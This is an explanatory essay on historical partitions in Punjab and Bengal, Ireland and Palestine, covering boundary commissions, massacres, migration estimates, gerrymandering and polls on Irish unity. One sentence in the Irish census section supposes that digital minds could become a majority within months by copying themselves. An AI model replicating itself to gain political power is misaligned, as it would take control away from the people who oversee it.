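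In her later book she goes further and blames the violence on the flawed process rather than on where the line was drawn. Virdee objects that people had many reasons to leave and that the border meant little to them at first. Lyallpur's large Sikh population, for example, left only in September, after appeals from a Sikh leader and the governor of West Punjab.

Massacres had also begun in March, so it is hard to blame secrecy for all the violence. Earlier publication would have helped police and civil servants prepare, but it could have shown armed groups which villages to attack first. Chester's case is strongest on the administrative chaos of mid-August.

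### How the violence spread in Punjab

The provincial government resigned in March 1947, and massacres of Sikhs and Hindus followed in the Rawalpindi district. In the village of Thoha Khalsa about ninety Sikh women died. Relatives killed some of them to keep attackers from raping or abducting them, and others jumped into a well for the same reason. Refugees carried news of the massacres east, where armed Sikh bands were forming.

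Historians disagree about how organised the later violence was. *Violence, Migration and the Making of the Refugee* (Virdee, 2018) describes one group of writers who emphasise frenzied mobs and another who emphasise political leaders and complicit police. Even Donald Horowitz, who sees much of the rioting as spontaneous, accepts that attacks on refugee trains involved some planning.

On 1 August Britain created the Punjab Boundary Force to protect twelve districts. The force was too small for the task, and its units contained Hindu, Muslim, Sikh and Christian soldiers. Cheema writes that by 25 August its commander was warning that a minor incident could make them fight each other. The new governments disbanded the force after about a month.

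Sikh bands were by then driving Muslims out of Amritsar and neighbouring districts. According to a statement written at the time, 10,000 people died in 24 hours across the border in Sheikhupura, and Muslim soldiers and police were among the killers. The same statement includes praise for the local president of the Muslim League for sheltering about 65 members of his friends' families. Attackers on both sides also raped and abducted women. Virdee cites one estimate of about 75,000 victims.

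Neither government had planned to exchange populations. In late August Pakistan's prime minister still hoped the refugees would go home, and many of them expected to. One man Virdee interviewed remembered people in his village locking their houses and telling the neighbours they would soon be back. The two governments made evacuation a priority only on 7 September. By 22 November a joint operation had helped 5.8 million people cross the Punjab border, including 3.4 million on foot and 1.8 million by train. Armed groups attacked the trains and walking convoys even when soldiers escorted them.

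Local authorities could greatly affect people's safety. Malerkotla, a small princely state with a Muslim ruler, kept order and remained safe for Muslims while people were killing each other in the surrounding districts. This supports the view that neighbours become dangerous when nobody is policing them. But a functioning government did not always protect people. Virdee cites the historian Ian Copland, who calls the expulsion of Muslims from two other princely states, Alwar and Bharatpur, systematic ethnic cleansing.

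### Why Bengal was different

Bengal's boundary commission had the same chairman, instructions and delay in publication as Punjab's, but people in Bengal moved more slowly. *The Big March* (Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian, 2008) found that by 1951 about 10.7 million migrants had arrived in the regions on either side of the western border and 3.2 million in those along the eastern border.

In Indian Punjab, the Muslim share of the population fell from 30% in 1931 to less than 2% in 1951. The Hindu and Sikh share in Pakistani Punjab fell from 22% to 0.16%. Both halves of Bengal kept large minorities. The Muslim share fell from about 30% to 19% in West Bengal, and the Hindu share fell from about 30% to 22% in the eastern half, which became East Pakistan.

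Neither the rushed, secret process nor the mixture of religions can by itself explain the slaughter in Punjab, because Bengal had both. People in Punjab had the massacres of March to avenge, and many men there had military training, including the combat veterans whom Saumitra Jha and Steven Wilkinson have studied. In Calcutta, where the killing had been terrible a year earlier, Mohandas Gandhi spent the weeks around independence trying to keep the peace, and he fasted in September until local leaders promised to stop the riots.

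Government policy widened the difference. India helped organise the exchange in Punjab but tried to prevent one in Bengal. In 1950, after new riots, Nehru and Pakistan's prime minister, Liaquat Ali Khan, agreed to protect minorities and help refugees who wanted to return. But Hindus kept leaving East Pakistan for decades, especially after further violence. Bengal avoided a catastrophe like Punjab's in 1947, but its minorities remained insecure.

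### Counting the dead and displaced

Most estimates of the number of people killed range from about 200,000 to one million. VoxDev's *Drawing the line* estimates that 180,000 to one million people were killed between March 1947 and January 1948. Dubnov and Robson put the deaths higher, at one to two million. Rioters destroyed many police records. Some estimates include people who died of hunger or disease while migrating, while others count only killings.

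The lower figures came partly from officials with reputations to protect. Mountbatten said no more than 250,000 people had died, and he welcomed an estimate of at most 200,000 by Penderel Moon, a British civil servant who had extrapolated from data on some of the affected districts. The Indian judge G. D. Khosla led an official inquiry meant to answer Pakistan's accusation of genocide. He estimated that 200,000 to 250,000 non-Muslims had died and thought the number of Muslims was probably similar, for a total of nearly 500,000. The historian Patrick French argued for a figure closer to one million.

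Bharadwaj and colleagues used censuses to estimate how many people moved. The 1951 censuses in both countries asked people whether they had migrated because of partition, which gave a total of 14.5 million arrivals. But nobody had counted those who left, so the researchers had to estimate how many Muslims would have lived in each Indian district without partition, and how many Hindus and Sikhs would have lived in each Pakistani district.

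They started from the 1931 census because they distrusted the 1941 census, which Radcliffe had used. To project each minority's population in 1951, they took the majority's growth since 1931, excluding migrants, and adjusted it for the difference between the two groups' growth rates from 1901 to 1921. They then subtracted the minority population that remained in 1951 to estimate the outflow. In their invented example, a district has 100,000 Muslims in 1931. The projection for 1951 is 200,000 and the actual count is 50,000, so the estimated outflow is 150,000.

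Across all districts, this method gave an outflow of 17.9 million. Subtracting the 14.5 million arrivals leaves 3.4 million people "missing". Some were murdered, and others died of disease or hunger. Some may have migrated elsewhere, and the method would also count people who converted to stay behind as having left.

The result is also very sensitive to the projection. If 120,000 people from the invented district reached the other country, 30,000 would be missing. But if the district's Muslim population would have grown only to 190,000, the number missing would be 20,000. Lowering the projected population by 5% reduces the estimate by a third.

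The figures for Punjab are more reliable than those for Bengal. Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate that about 2.2 million people went missing in Punjab, including roughly 16% of the migrants from each side. They report that a team led by Kenneth Hill reached 2.2 to 2.9 million with a different method. Bengal's losses are harder to attribute to partition because of the famine of 1943. In *The partition of India* (2005), Hill, Seltzer and colleagues found a sharp slowdown in Bengal's population growth that migration could not explain, and thought the famine was the probable cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate that 1.3 million people went missing in Bengal, but warn against treating all of them as victims of partition.

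In their data, migrants tended to settle in the places that others had left. Delhi, for example, lost about 450,000 people and gained about 500,000. The researchers could not trace individual houses, but the pattern suggests that refugees took over the property of those who had fled. Many families would then have had nothing to go back to, which may explain why so few people returned.

### The minorities that remained

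About 35 million Muslims still lived in India in 1951, roughly a tenth of its population. They made up 14% at the 2011 census and now number about 200 million. Hindus make up about 2% of Pakistan's population and live mostly in the southern province of Sindh. In Bangladesh, formerly East Pakistan, the Hindu share of the population had fallen to about 8% by 2022.

Many of Pakistan's Hindus have continued to face discrimination, and some have been forced to convert, although partition theorists expect small minorities to be safe. India's much larger Muslim minority has suffered repeated riots, including those in Gujarat in 2002, which killed more than a thousand people, most of them Muslims. Hindus and Muslims remain mixed across much of India, but the country has not had a nationwide civil war between them.

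### Kashmir

Partition also turned a dispute over the princely state of Kashmir into a conflict between two armies. Most of the state's people were Muslim, but its ruler was Hindu and at first joined neither country. In October 1947, after a revolt in the west of the state, armed tribesmen entered from Pakistan. The ruler joined India in return for military help, and Pakistan later sent its own army. A ceasefire at the start of 1949 left each country with part of the territory.

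India and Pakistan fought over Kashmir again in 1965, and after their 1971 war they slightly altered the ceasefire line and renamed it the Line of Control. An insurgency began in the Indian-administered part in 1989 and has killed tens of thousands of people. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, they fought a limited war in the mountains around Kargil.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near the Kashmiri town of Pahalgam. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the 1960 water treaty. Pakistan denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. As of late 2026, the Line of Control still divides Kashmir, and neither country has given up its claim.

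Kashmir is difficult for both sides of the partition debate, because each has an argument about it that may be right. If India had stayed united, India and Pakistan would not have fought wars over Kashmir. But a partition theorist could reply that the 1947 settlement never decided which country Kashmir belonged to, so the wars show the danger of leaving a partition incomplete.

### Bangladesh and the enclaves

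Pakistan originally consisted of two territories with about a thousand miles of India between them. Most Pakistanis lived in the east and spoke Bengali, but West Pakistanis dominated the army and civil service. In 1970 an eastern party, the Awami League, won a majority in the national parliament. The military rulers delayed handing over power and in March 1971 sent troops to crush the movement for self-rule. Estimates of the dead range from about 300,000 to three million. About ten million refugees, most of them Hindus, fled to India. India entered the war openly in December and defeated the Pakistani army in two weeks, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

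The war supports the critics' warning that new divisions can open within the majority, since a common religion did not hold Pakistan together. Partitionists can point out that Pakistan and Bangladesh have not fought each other since they separated.

Scattered pieces of land along the border were a smaller problem but took even longer to resolve. The princely state of Cooch Behar, which joined India in 1949, had owned land across its border for centuries, and its neighbours had owned land inside it. Partition left these pieces surrounded by a foreign country. There were 111 pieces of India inside Bangladesh and 51 pieces of Bangladesh inside India. One was a piece of India inside a piece of Bangladesh, which was inside a larger piece of India within Bangladesh.

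More than 50,000 people lived in these enclaves, often without schools, electricity or police. India and Bangladesh agreed in 1974 to exchange the enclaves but did not do so until 2015. The residents had a peaceful choice of which country to belong to. Nearly all of them preferred to change nationality and stay at home, and fewer than 1,000 moved.

### Two readings of 1947

Punjab provides the best evidence for Kaufmann's view that partition reduced violence in India. After its religious groups were almost completely separated, large-scale killing between Hindus and Muslims did not return, though this is partly because so few Muslims remained in Indian Punjab and so few Hindus in Pakistani Punjab. But in the 1980s and early 1990s, a Sikh separatist insurgency and the government's response killed thousands of people in Indian Punjab.

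Critics such as O'Leary think partition gave people more to fear. They can point to Bengal, where the communities stayed mixed without slaughter on Punjab's scale. Chester thinks the partition settled some political conflicts but caused new violence, and that policymakers should treat partition as a last resort.

A united India might have kept one army and avoided the wars with Pakistan. It might instead have had a weak central government, provinces trying to leave and a civil war in which the army split. The events of 1947 cannot show which was more likely, and neither can the comparison between Punjab and Bengal, because Britain divided both.

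The answer also depends on when the alternative would have begun. The historian Nicholas Mansergh, quoted in History Ireland, thought that "the time of choice comes early", while two communities still stand side by side, and that it has probably passed once they face each other. A federation agreed in the 1930s might have worked, even if one was impossible by June 1947. In that case, partition could have been both Mountbatten's least bad option and a disaster that earlier leaders could have avoided.

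## Ireland, 1920–1925 and after

Far fewer people died when Britain partitioned Ireland than when it partitioned India, and for almost fifty years the border seemed to work fairly well. Then, from the late 1960s, about 3,500 people died in a conflict fought mostly inside Northern Ireland, where the border had left a large Catholic minority.

### Nine counties, six or four

In the election of December 1918, Sinn Féin, which wanted an Irish republic, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. Most Protestants in the northern province of Ulster were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. The British government asked a cabinet committee led by Walter Long, a unionist, for a plan. According to RTÉ's *Road to Partition*, the committee had no nationalist members and consulted no nationalists.

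Long's committee proposed separate parliaments for the north and south, and it first wanted the northern one to govern all nine counties of Ulster. Unionist leaders preferred six. Since 1912, politicians had also discussed a smaller area of the four counties with Protestant majorities. The 1911 census gives the religious balance of each.

| Area | Population | Catholic share |
|---|---|---|
| Nine counties | 1.58 million | 44% |
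| Six counties | 1.25 million | 34% |
| Four counties | 1.05 million | 30% |

The committee liked the nine counties because they were evenly divided. It argued that this option "minimises the division of Ireland on purely religious lines" (quoted in History Ireland's *The Government of Ireland Act 1920*). The plan also included a Council of Ireland, with members from both parliaments. Moore writes in *A century of partition* that its designers expected the council to grow peacefully into a single Irish parliament.

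Unionists wanted a majority they could rely on. Charles Craig, a unionist MP, told the House of Commons that they would have a majority of only three or four in a nine-county parliament of 64 members, but about ten in a six-county parliament of 52. Long had by then offered them the six counties "for good" in return for their votes, according to History Ireland's *100 YEARS AGO*. The deal left out about 70,000 Protestants in the other three counties, Cavan, Donegal and Monaghan.

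The six-county option added Fermanagh and Tyrone to the four-county one, and both had Catholic majorities of about 55%. Unionists took them because they thought six counties were the most they could hold. Leaving them out would have put 114,000 Catholics and 91,000 Protestants on the southern side of the border, reducing the total number of people in the minority on either side by only about 23,000, out of more than 750,000.

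### Belfast, 1920–1922

On 21 July 1920, while the bill was still before Parliament, crowds drove thousands of Catholics out of their jobs in Belfast's shipyards. They also expelled Protestant socialists and trade unionists, whom they called "rotten Prods". Similar expulsions followed at other large firms. Estimates of how many workers lost their jobs range from 8,000 to 11,000, according to The Belfast Pogrom (2022), a history website. The site also cites the historian Robert Lynch's estimate that the violence forced 8,000 Catholics and 2,000 Protestants to move within the city.

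The site's latest list of the dead, The Belfast Pogrom (2026), has 501 names. Nationalists, meaning Catholic civilians and members of republican organisations, make up 56% of them. The other 44% are Protestant civilians, police and soldiers. Since only 24% of Belfast's people were Catholic, the death rate among Catholics was roughly four times as high as among everyone else. The word "pogrom" is disputed. Nationalists used it at the time, but University College Cork points out in its study of the period's deaths that British troops and police tried to stop the violence. Some policemen, however, murdered Catholics in their homes in revenge for attacks by the Irish Republican Army.

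Until October 1921 the deaths were almost even, with 80 nationalists and 84 unionists killed. In November Britain gave control of policing to the new unionist government, which remobilised the Ulster Special Constabulary, a largely Protestant force. Over the next twelve months 334 people died, 198 of them nationalists. The IRA also escalated, bombing trams full of shipyard workers in November 1921 and beginning an offensive in May 1922, the worst month, when 75 people died. The killing faded that summer, after the offensive had failed and the government had begun interning suspects without trial.

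These expulsions probably had more to do with anger at IRA killings and competition for jobs after the First World War than with any attempt to influence the border, because Belfast would have been in Northern Ireland under all three options. But the rise in deaths after November 1921 suggests that giving one community control of the police can make a conflict deadlier.

### The Boundary Commission

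The treaty that ended Ireland's war of independence in December 1921 allowed Northern Ireland to opt out of the new Irish Free State, which Northern Ireland did a year later. Under Article 12, a commission of three would then redraw the border according to the wishes of the inhabitants, "so far as may be compatible with economic and geographic conditions". The Irish negotiators expected to gain Fermanagh, Tyrone, Derry city and the town of Newry, and hoped the rest of Northern Ireland would be too small to survive.

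But the article did not require a vote, define the areas in which the commission should measure people's wishes, or specify what to do if those wishes conflicted with economics. Cyril Radcliffe's later instructions in India were similarly vague.

The commission began work in late 1924. Northern Ireland refused to appoint a member, so Britain chose J. R. Fisher, a former editor of a unionist newspaper. Eoin MacNeill, a minister, represented the Free State. Richard Feetham, a South African judge, was chairman, and his reading of Article 12 largely decided the outcome. He held that economic and geographic conditions overrode local wishes, and that Northern Ireland had to remain recognisably the same territory. He also concluded that the commission had no power to hold a vote. He kept Newry in the north because of its economic ties there, despite its large Catholic majority.

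The commission planned to transfer about 31,000 people to the Free State and about 7,600 to Northern Ireland. Only about 28,000 of the 430,000 Catholics in the six counties would have come under the Free State. On 7 November 1925 the *Morning Post*, a London newspaper, published a leaked account of the plan. People in the Free State were outraged, especially because the plan would give part of Donegal to Northern Ireland, and MacNeill resigned.

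On 3 December the three governments agreed to leave the border where it was. They also abandoned the Council of Ireland, which had never met, and Britain released the Free State from its share of the United Kingdom's public debt. The commission's report stayed secret until 1969.

### How a minority lost its influence

Many northern nationalists had refused to take part in the new institutions, partly because they expected the commission to move them into the Free State. Unionists therefore changed the electoral rules with little opposition. Partly to protect minorities, Britain had introduced proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. The Northern Ireland government abolished it for local elections in 1922 and then redrew the electoral boundaries. Nationalists lost control of several councils in majority-Catholic areas.

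Derry shows how the boundaries worked. An official inquiry under the Scottish judge John Cameron published these figures for the city's voters in 1967.

| Ward | Catholic voters | Other voters | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 10,047 | 1,138 | 8 non-unionist |
| North | 2,530 | 3,946 | 8 unionist |
| Waterside | 1,852 | 3,697 | 4 unionist |

Catholics made up 62% of the voters, but unionists had 12 of the 20 seats. Most Catholics lived in a single ward, which they won with far more votes than they needed. Unionists won the other two wards by much smaller margins.

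The government also abolished proportional representation for the Northern Ireland parliament in 1929. Nationalists kept about the same number of seats there. The change did more harm to Labour and independent unionists, who might have made elections about something other than the border. The Ulster Unionist Party governed without a break until 1972.

Housing mattered politically because only householders, their spouses and some business owners could vote in local elections. A council that gave a house to a Catholic couple was usually giving its opponents two votes. The rule also denied the vote to poor Protestants without a house of their own. In 1968 a council in County Tyrone gave a house in the village of Caledon to an unmarried 19-year-old Protestant woman while Catholic families were waiting, and a nationalist MP occupied the house in protest.

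The government had meant to reserve a third of the places in the police for Catholics, but few joined, and they held only about a tenth by the late 1960s. The Special Powers Act of 1922 let ministers imprison people without trial, and they used it mainly against nationalists.

The political scientist John Whyte later concluded that the discrimination was real but uneven. It was worst in elections, public employment and policing, and in the west, where unionists were weakest. Unionists defended their policies by pointing out that many nationalists rejected the state and that the Irish constitution of 1937 claimed its territory. But excluding Catholics from power gave them little reason to accept the state, which helped to sustain the opposition that unionists feared.

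For decades this caused little bloodshed. Riots in Belfast in 1935 killed around ten people. An IRA campaign along the border from 1956 to 1962 killed fewer than twenty, and the IRA called it off for lack of public support.

### From civil rights to the Troubles

The Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association, founded in 1967, wanted an equal vote in local elections, fair electoral boundaries, fair allocation of houses and an end to the Special Powers Act. It did not ask for a new border. On 5 October 1968 police attacked a civil rights march in Derry with batons, and television pictures caused outrage abroad. The government promised reforms, which angered many unionists and came too slowly for the protesters.

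In August 1969 riots in Derry spread to Belfast, where crowds burned whole streets of mostly Catholic homes. Britain sent in troops. Many Catholics welcomed them at first, but support for a new faction, the Provisional IRA, grew as the army searched Catholic districts and the government interned hundreds of people without trial. In January 1972 soldiers shot 13 people dead at a march in Derry, and a fourteenth died later. Britain suspended the Northern Ireland parliament that March. Almost 500 people died in the conflict that year, more than in any other year of it.

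The conflict became known as the Troubles. The researcher Malcolm Sutton attributes nearly 60% of the roughly 3,500 deaths to republican groups such as the IRA, about 30% to loyalist groups and about 10% to the British and Northern Irish security forces. More than half of the dead were civilians. The dead included about 1,500 Catholics and about 1,300 Protestants from Northern Ireland. More than nine in ten deaths occurred in Northern Ireland, though bombs also killed people in England and the Republic of Ireland.

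In 1972 British officials secretly considered a second partition, with a new border and the transfer of hundreds of thousands of people. They concluded that it would fail unless the government used force ruthlessly.

### The Protestants in the south

The border also left about 327,000 Protestants and other non-Catholics in the south, where they made up 10% of the population in 1911. By 1926 their number had fallen by a third, by 1991 only about 3% of people there were Protestant, and the south had no conflict like the Troubles.

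Historians disagree about why the Protestant population in the south fell early on. British soldiers and officials left with their families, many young men had died in the First World War, and Protestants had fewer children than Catholics. Violence also drove some away. In April 1922 gunmen killed 13 Protestants in west Cork, and arsonists burned nearly 300 country houses across the south between 1920 and 1923. The historian Peter Hart compared some of this to ethnic cleansing, although he later softened that judgement. Andy Bielenberg, who has tried to separate the causes, attributes at most about 16,000 departures to the violence. Later, the Catholic Church's rule that children of mixed marriages should be raised Catholic reduced the minority further.

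The simplest explanation for the peace, which fits Kaufmann's theory, is that southern Protestants were too few to threaten anyone or to hope for a different government. But the Free State also kept proportional representation and gave former unionists about half of the government's first nominations to the Senate. Many Protestants had land, businesses or professions to protect, and Britain never claimed the territory on their behalf. Protestants did not rebel even in the border counties of Cavan, Donegal and Monaghan, where they made up about a fifth of the population.

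The two minorities differed in size, treatment and outside support, so nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. A smaller Catholic minority might have threatened unionists less, but the actual minority's size did not force anyone to draw Derry's wards as they did.

Partition stopped unionists and nationalists from fighting over who would govern the whole island. The two new governments never went to war with each other, although nationalists in the south fought a civil war over the Anglo-Irish Treaty in 1922–23 that killed about 1,500 people. An observer in 1965 could reasonably have called partition a success. The Troubles were a different kind of failure, because they took place inside Northern Ireland and grew partly out of how its unionist majority had governed for fifty years.

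### The 1998 agreement

Britain first tried to end the Troubles through power-sharing in 1974, but a strike by loyalist workers brought down the new executive within five months. By the 1990s neither the IRA nor the British army expected to win outright, and the main paramilitary groups had declared ceasefires. The British and Irish governments and most Northern Irish parties reached the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998. In referendums that May, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Republic supported it.

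The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 left the border where it was but made it matter less in daily life. Anyone born in Northern Ireland to a parent with settled status can be British, Irish or both. Unionists and nationalists have to govern together in Belfast, and ministers from north and south meet in a joint council. The Republic gave up its constitutional claim to the north, while Britain agreed that a majority there could vote to leave the United Kingdom. Police reforms brought in many more Catholics. Customs checks at the border had already ended in 1993 because both countries belonged to the European single market, and after the army took down its watchtowers, people could drive across without stopping.

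A bomb in Omagh killed 29 people in August 1998, but political killings have since become rare. The agreement is good evidence that two communities can reduce violence without living apart, but weaker evidence that they could have done so in 1972, before the paramilitaries were ready to stop and the two governments were willing to work together.

### Brexit and a vote on unity

In 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, although 56% of voters in Northern Ireland wanted to stay. Leaving would make the Irish border an edge of the EU's single market, where goods normally have to be checked. To avoid checks there, the UK and the EU agreed instead to some checks on goods entering Northern Ireland from Great Britain. Many unionists saw this as a new border within their own country, and their largest party stayed out of the power-sharing government for two years. The Windsor Framework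 of 2023 reduced the checks. Ten years after the referendum, RTÉ reported that half of Northern Ireland's voters still considered being a Leaver or a Remainer very important to their identity.

British law requires the secretary of state for Northern Ireland to call a referendum if a majority seems likely to vote for a united Ireland. Hayward and Rosher (2025) point out that the law does not explain how to judge this. On a visit to Belfast in August 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a vote was "off the table" (Savage, 2026).

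The 2021 census found that 45.7% of people in Northern Ireland were Catholic or had grown up in a Catholic family, compared with 43.5% from Protestant or other Christian backgrounds. It took a century for unionists to lose the population majority that the six counties were meant to guarantee, but a minority of digital minds might become a majority within months by copying themselves.

Religion does not fully determine how people in Northern Ireland would vote on Irish unity. In the 2025 Northern Ireland Life and Times survey, published by the research centre ARK, 69% of Catholics said they would vote for unity and 13% against. Protestants opposed it by 80% to 7%, and people with no religion were almost evenly split. Overall, 36% supported unity and 45% opposed it, compared with 22% and 55% in the 2017 survey.

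A LucidTalk (2026) poll in late October found a much closer contest, with 42% for unity and 46% for the union, according to Phoblacht's *Growing momentum towards United Ireland* (2026), an article in Sinn Féin's newspaper. The gap had been ten points in February 2024. But the University of Liverpool's *Northern Ireland public opinion survey shows majority wish to remain in UK* (2026), based on fieldwork in May, found a majority for the union and no movement towards unity.

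Differences between pollsters can be larger than the changes they are trying to measure. Melaugh's *Unification* lists two polls from early 2020, one with 45% for unity and the other with 29%. Online panels may attract people who care more about politics, while the Life and Times survey includes many who never vote. Support for unity has probably grown since 2017, but none of the 2025 or 2026 results suggests that unity would clearly win.

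If unification won a vote, unionists would become a minority in a state many of them do not want. The Irish Times' *Support for Irish unification growing in Northern Ireland, poll finds* (2025) reported that 20% of Northern Protestants would find this "almost impossible to accept", down from 32% in 2022. In November 2026 the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, announced a study of the constitutional options. One of them is a united Ireland that keeps a separate government in Belfast, so the 1920 border could survive as an internal boundary.

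## Palestine, 1937–1949 and after

Arab leaders rejected both the British plan of 1937 to divide Palestine and the United Nations plan of 1947. In India, the leaders of the two main parties had accepted partition before it happened, but in Palestine the Arab majority never did.

Britain had governed Palestine since the First World War, under a mandate from the League of Nations. It had promised in the Balfour Declaration of 1917 to support a "national home" there for the Jewish people. Jews were about 11% of the population in the 1922 census and about a third by 1947, mainly because of immigration from Europe. The British government's *Political History of Palestine under British Administration* (1947) quotes the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann as telling the Paris peace conference in 1919 that he hoped for 70,000 to 80,000 Jewish immigrants a year, and for a Jewish government once Jews formed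 a large majority. Arab leaders wanted independence while Arabs were still the majority.

### The Peel Commission's plan

In April 1936 an Arab general strike turned into a revolt, and Britain sent a commission under Robert Peel to find the causes. The Palestine Royal Commission (1937) concluded that Britain could not keep its promises to both peoples. It thought it wrong to put 400,000 Jews under Arab rule, or a million Arabs under Jewish rule if Jews became the majority. It also considered self-governing cantons under a central government, but expected both sides to see that government as alien.

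The commission therefore recommended two states. The Jewish state would have Galilee and most of the coastal plain, about 5,000 square kilometres, or a fifth of Palestine. Most of the rest would join Transjordan in an Arab state. Britain would keep Jerusalem, Bethlehem and a corridor to the sea at Jaffa, and would temporarily run four mixed towns. Because Jews paid more tax per person, the Jewish state would pay the Arab state a subsidy.

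The commission roughly estimated that 225,000 Arabs lived in the area of the Jewish state, not counting the mixed towns, and 1,250 Jews lived in the area of the Arab state. It called these minorities the most serious obstacle to the plan and wanted to transfer them, whether the transfer was "voluntary or otherwise". It admitted that Palestine had no spare farmland for so many people, but hoped that irrigation in Transjordan and the Jordan Valley would create some.

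### The Greek–Turkish exchange

The commission's precedent was the exchange of populations between Greece and Turkey. Greece had invaded western Anatolia in 1919 and lost the war in 1922. Roughly a million Orthodox Christians fled to Greece as the Turkish army advanced. In January 1923 the two governments signed a convention at Lausanne that barred these refugees from returning without permission. It also forced most of the Orthodox Christians still in Turkey to move to Greece, and most of Greece's Muslims to move to Turkey.

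Officials used religion to decide who had to leave. Orthodox Christians from central Anatolia who spoke only Turkish went to Greece, and Greek-speaking Muslims from Crete went to Turkey. Those who were moved lost their old nationality and received that of their new country. A commission of four Greeks, four Turks and three neutral members supervised the transport and was supposed to value the property people left behind. The convention exempted the Greeks of Istanbul and the Muslims of Western Thrace, each a community of around 100,000.

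Peel's commission said that the Greek-Turkish exchange had moved 1.3 million Greeks and 400,000 Turks, and praised the two governments for completing it in about eighteen months. This was misleading, because most of the Greeks had already fled. Only about 190,000 Greeks moved under the convention, along with some 350,000 Muslims. The exchange shows that two governments can complete an expulsion and make it permanent, but it doesn't show that they can move 1.7 million people in an orderly way.

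Its supporters can point out that Greece and Turkey signed a treaty of friendship in 1930 and have not fought a full-scale war with each other since 1922. With the help of international loans, Greece also settled many refugees on land that Muslims had left. But tens of thousands of refugees died of disease and hunger in the first years, and few families received full compensation because the two governments cancelled most claims against each other in 1930. The historian Philipp Ther, in *The Dark Side of Nation-States*, classes forced resettlement under a treaty as ethnic cleansing and regards "population exchange" as a euphemism.

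The minorities exempted from the exchange had different fates. Mobs attacked Greek homes and shops in Istanbul in 1955, Turkey expelled thousands of Greek citizens in 1964, and only a few thousand Greeks remain in the city. Western Thrace still has a Muslim minority of about its original size, which has faced discrimination but no comparable attack. Leaving people behind therefore did not make their expulsion inevitable, though a partitionist might conclude from Istanbul that the exchange should have included them.

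Greece and Turkey had also agreed to the exchange after a decisive war. Peel's commission hoped for the same agreement from Arab and Jewish leaders, who had reached no such settlement. Some Zionists objected too. Dubnov and Robson quote Vladimir Jabotinsky, leader of the Zionist right, calling transfer a crime from a Jewish point of view. He feared how an internationally approved precedent would affect the Jews of eastern Europe.

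### Why Britain dropped the plan

The Zionist congress of 1937 disliked Peel's borders but authorised its leaders to negotiate for better ones. Palestinian Arabs rejected partition entirely. The revolt, which had paused in late 1936, resumed in September 1937 with the assassination of the British district commissioner for Galilee, a largely Arab region that the plan assigned to the Jewish state. The revolt peaked in 1938.

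This is some of the best evidence in the four cases that the prospect of a border can itself cause violence, because Britain was still firmly in control and had no date for leaving. It isn't conclusive, because the revolt had begun before anyone proposed partition, and Britain made it worse by banning the main Arab political body and deporting several of its leaders.

Britain then appointed a second commission, under John Woodhead, to work out the details. The Palestine Partition Commission (1938) found that Peel's Jewish state, including its mixed towns, would contain almost as many Arabs as Jews, and that Arabs owned about four-fifths of the land. It concluded that moving most of these Arabs was impossible. It also expected the 90,000 Arabs of Galilee to resist Jewish rule by force, and wrote that even if they were defeated, the region would remain "a running sore".

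The commission's majority preferred its Plan C, which reduced the Jewish state to a strip of coast with about 5% of Palestine's land. Even under this plan, the Arab state could not have supported itself financially. Thomas Reid, one of the four members, thought Plan C impracticable as well, and listed the absence of consent as his first reason. Britain abandoned partition that November. The next year, just before the Holocaust, it limited Jewish immigration to 75,000 over five years.

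### The United Nations plan

In 1947 Britain referred the question of Palestine to the United Nations, which set up an eleven-member special committee, UNSCOP. Seven members supported partition and three preferred a federation. The majority's *Partition Plan for Palestine* (1947) proposed an Arab state and a Jewish state, each made up of three pieces that met at two crossing points. The states would share a currency, a customs union and a joint economic board, on which three foreign members could break ties. Jerusalem and its surroundings, including Bethlehem, would belong to neither state. An international governor who was neither Arab nor Jewish would run the city, with police recruited abroad.

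The General Assembly changed the map before the vote, mainly by giving the Arab town of Jaffa and part of the southern desert to the Arab state. The final version gave the Jewish state about 56% of the territory and the Arab state about 43%, according to Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Resolution 181, what the UN General Assembly said, what Israel said*. The Arab state would have had 807,000 Arabs and 10,000 Jews, and Jerusalem 105,000 Arabs and 100,000 Jews.

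The Jewish state was much harder to make homogeneous, as its expected population under each plan shows.

| Plan | Jews in the Jewish state | Arabs in the Jewish state | Arab share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peel's plan, as adjusted in 1938 | 305,000 | 295,000 | 49% |
| Plan B, without Galilee, 1938 | 300,000 | 188,000 | 39% |
| Plan C, 1938 | 226,000 | 54,000 | 19% |
| UNSCOP, September 1947 | 498,000 | 407,000 | 45% |
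| Final UN plan, November 1947 | 498,000 | 325,000 | 39% |

The 1947 figures leave out the Bedouin. UNSCOP counted about 90,000 of them in its version of the Jewish state, and including them would have made the Jewish and Arab populations there almost equal.

UNSCOP called the Arab minority in the proposed Jewish state "the demerit of the scheme" but thought it unavoidable unless the Arab majority governed all of Palestine. It proposed no population transfer, but each state would have to guarantee equal rights, schools in the minority's language and compensation for any land it took. Residents could choose the other state's citizenship. Peel's commission had thought partition would fail without transfer, while UNSCOP relied on a new government to keep its promises during a conflict over its existence.

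Both groups of planners also saw a border as a way to end the argument over population numbers. UNSCOP thought that immigration, more than anything else, made cooperation in one state impossible, and it expected Arabs to object less once the Jewish state had a fixed border. Caviola's proposal has a similar purpose. But the planners' argument works only if people trust the border to stay fixed, and most Arab leaders did not.

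### Acceptance and refusal

Abba Hillel Silver gave the Jewish Agency's answer on 2 October 1947. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Presentation of the Jewish case by representatives of the Jewish Agency* (1947), he called the plan a heavy sacrifice. He believed the original promise had included Transjordan, so the Jewish state would get less than an eighth of the land promised. He also wanted the state to have western Galilee and the Jewish districts of Jerusalem. But the Agency would recommend accepting the plan if it created a state immediately and let in Jewish refugees, at a time when many Holocaust survivors were about to spend a third winter in camps.

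Jamal Husseini had spoken for the Arab Higher Committee three days earlier. In the United Nations' *The Arab Case Stated by Mr. Jamal Husseini* (1947), he argued that the Arabs of Palestine had the same right to their country as any other nation, and that Britain had never owned Palestine and so could not promise it to anyone. He said that if a connection from two thousand years ago created a right to land, Arabs could claim Spain. He proposed a single democratic Arab state that would protect its minorities, and rejected both partition and the federal scheme.

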